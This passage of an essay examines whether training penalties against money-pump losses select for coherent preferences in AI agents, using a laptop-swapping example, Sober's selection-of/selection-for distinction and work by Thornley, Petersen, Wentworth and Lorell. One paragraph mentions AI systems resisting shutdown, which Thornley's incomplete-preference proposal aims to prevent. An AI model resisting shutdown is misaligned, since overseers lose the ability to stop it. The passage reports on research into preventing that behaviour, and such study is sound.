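Customers also can't see inside a model. A company that stops the laptop swaps with a filter will keep its customers just as well as one that trains a coherent agent, and will probably spend less. Competition therefore favours products that don't lose money, whether or not the models inside them have consistent preferences.

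### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* makes this problem precise. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy Sober used to illustrate the distinction. The toy contains balls of different sizes and colours, and four platforms with holes that get narrower toward the bottom. The smallest balls fall all the way through. If they are all green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* their size.

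Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, says there is selection for a trait if and only if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Hearts both pump blood and make thumping noises, but there is selection only for pumping, because the noise doesn't help an animal survive.

Sober was replying to Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who argued that when two traits always occur together, there can't be selection for one and not the other. He answered that experiments can separate such traits. A biologist could muffle a heart's sound while letting it pump, or stop the pumping but keep the sound, and see which animals do well. In the laboratory, biologists can disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both.

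Suppose the developer penalizes every agent that pays for the whole laptop circuit. At least four habits would avoid the penalty. Laptop D is faster than A and lasts just as long.

| Habit | Seller's circuit, starting from A | Free swap of A for D | Choices between pairs of A, B and C in fresh conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every swap | Keeps A | Refuses | Keeps whichever it starts with |
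| Stick with the current laptop unless another is at least as good in speed and battery life, and better in one | Keeps A | Accepts | Keeps whichever it starts with |
| Remember past swaps and never take back a laptop | Ends with B, $2 poorer | Accepts | Shows the old cycle |
| Take the faster laptop | Keeps A | Accepts | Always chooses the faster one |

Only the last habit gives the agent a complete and consistent ranking of the laptops, but all four earn the same reward. The penalty therefore selects against completing the circuit, without favoring the coherent habit over the other three.

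The last two columns serve the same purpose as Sober's muffled heart. Offering a free swap for a plainly better laptop identifies the agent that refuses everything. To identify the others, the developer can ask about each pair in a fresh conversation and vary which laptop the agent starts with. An agent that relied on its memory of the trades will show the old cycle again, and one that sticks with what it has will choose differently depending on its starting laptop. These tests take little effort, but a developer who only wants the refunds to stop has no reason to run them.

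### Escaping money pumps with incomplete preferences

An agent with the second habit in the table has no preference between A and B, because each is better in one respect. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and it doesn't maximize expected utility. Still, no seller can lead it through a series of swaps back to the laptop it started with, because every swap it accepts leaves it with a better laptop.

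Under Thornley's more flexible rule, such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. The agent that can't compare laptop A with a bicycle may swap A for the bicycle, but may not then pay $1 to swap back. The rule never makes it act against a preference, because the agent has no preference between the bicycle and A with $1 less.

Thornley shows that this works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from the end. Such an agent goes on to a later choice only if at least one option there is no worse than what it gives up. It can therefore always find an option that the rule allows and that is no worse than any of the others.

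The rule can't help the original shopping agent until its preferences stop being cyclic. Suppose the agent pays $1 to swap A for C, turning down A, and then refuses to pay another $1 for B. If the seller then offers A for a further $1, the agent can't follow the rule. By its own preferences, keeping C is worse than the offer of B it just refused, and buying A back, at a total cost of $2, is worse than never having sold it.

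The rule also depends on memory. If the seller makes each offer in a separate conversation and the agent keeps no notes, the agent won't know that it once turned down A, and may pay $1 to get A back.

Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), proves more with a related rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans that its preferences allow and picks one that wasn't worse, at any earlier point, than another of those plans. This protects it from sure losses, both those its preferences would force it to accept and those they would merely permit. The proofs cover uncertain outcomes and don't need full transitivity, but they do require that the agent has no cycle containing a strict preference, which again excludes the laptop cycle.

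Petersen and Thornley care about this because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. If an agent had to complete its preferences to avoid exploitation, the proposal would fail.

One worry is that the agent completes its preferences in practice anyway, because each arbitrary choice limits what it can do later. Petersen compares this with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but it still doesn't prefer hay. Petersen proves that an agent that meets options it had never considered will always have some gaps in its preferences, however many choices it faces. A critic can reply that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves just like an agent with complete preferences, so the rule only makes it complete its preferences at the start.

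John Wentworth and David Lorell make a different argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. They imagine sharing a pizza, where each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities correctly, they will have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both expect to gain. Whenever both give up their vetoes, their joint preferences become complete.

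Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences tend not to last, and suggest that a designer, evolution or a training algorithm might complete them in advance. They acknowledge some gaps in the argument. The friends in the basic model ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, and they might not agree on a contract if they expected different offers.

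Even if the argument succeeds, the friends' loss is of a different kind, because they miss a better pizza rather than having money taken from them. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that competition stops people from pumping resources out of a system, but gives it no equally strong reason to avoid preferences that depend on where it starts. The other speaker replies that the system would then pass up free gains. Both can be right, but a developer who works from records of exploitation will see only the trades that cost users money, not the better trades that the agent never made. A penalty based on those records can remove a cycle without completing any preferences. Training that rewards the agent for its total gains could do more, with or without exploiters.

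### What would make the claim meaningful

The claim that late penalties select for coherence is stronger than the trivial claim that developers sometimes fix faults that cost money. A developer could check the stronger claim in four ways.

First, the penalty can select for coherence only if the flaw would recur without it, meaning the successor would still accept the swaps. The developer can test this by training a second successor without the penalized examples and comparing the two.

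The developer must also have correctly identified the cause of the loss. An agent with consistent preferences can lose money because it believes a false claim about battery life. To rule this out, the developer can give the old model accurate specifications and ask about each pair of laptops separately. If the cycle disappears, the developer should have trained the later model to check facts, and the penalty would improve coherence only by luck.

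The third requirement is that later models retain the correction. In the Price example, a loss of 0.05 in transmission outweighed a gain of 0.02 from selection. One corrected successor isn't enough evidence, since a developer may lose the correction the next time it starts from a base model. It would be better to test the model after the corrected one. If that model stays consistent only because the developer keeps adding the same examples, the developer's records preserve the correction, and coherence will last as long as the company keeps using them.

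Finally, what the successor learns has to apply beyond the recorded trades. Dalla Riva proves that a language model can reach the best possible score in training while treating two situations as the same, if its training text never distinguishes them. The model can then do worse than necessary in use, where the difference matters. Pressure to keep a model simple tends to remove the distinctions that help least in training. If every circuit in training involves laptops, an agent can get a perfect score without learning anything about bicycles. The developer should therefore test the successor with new goods, new sellers and longer circuits, and include swaps that a sensible buyer would accept.
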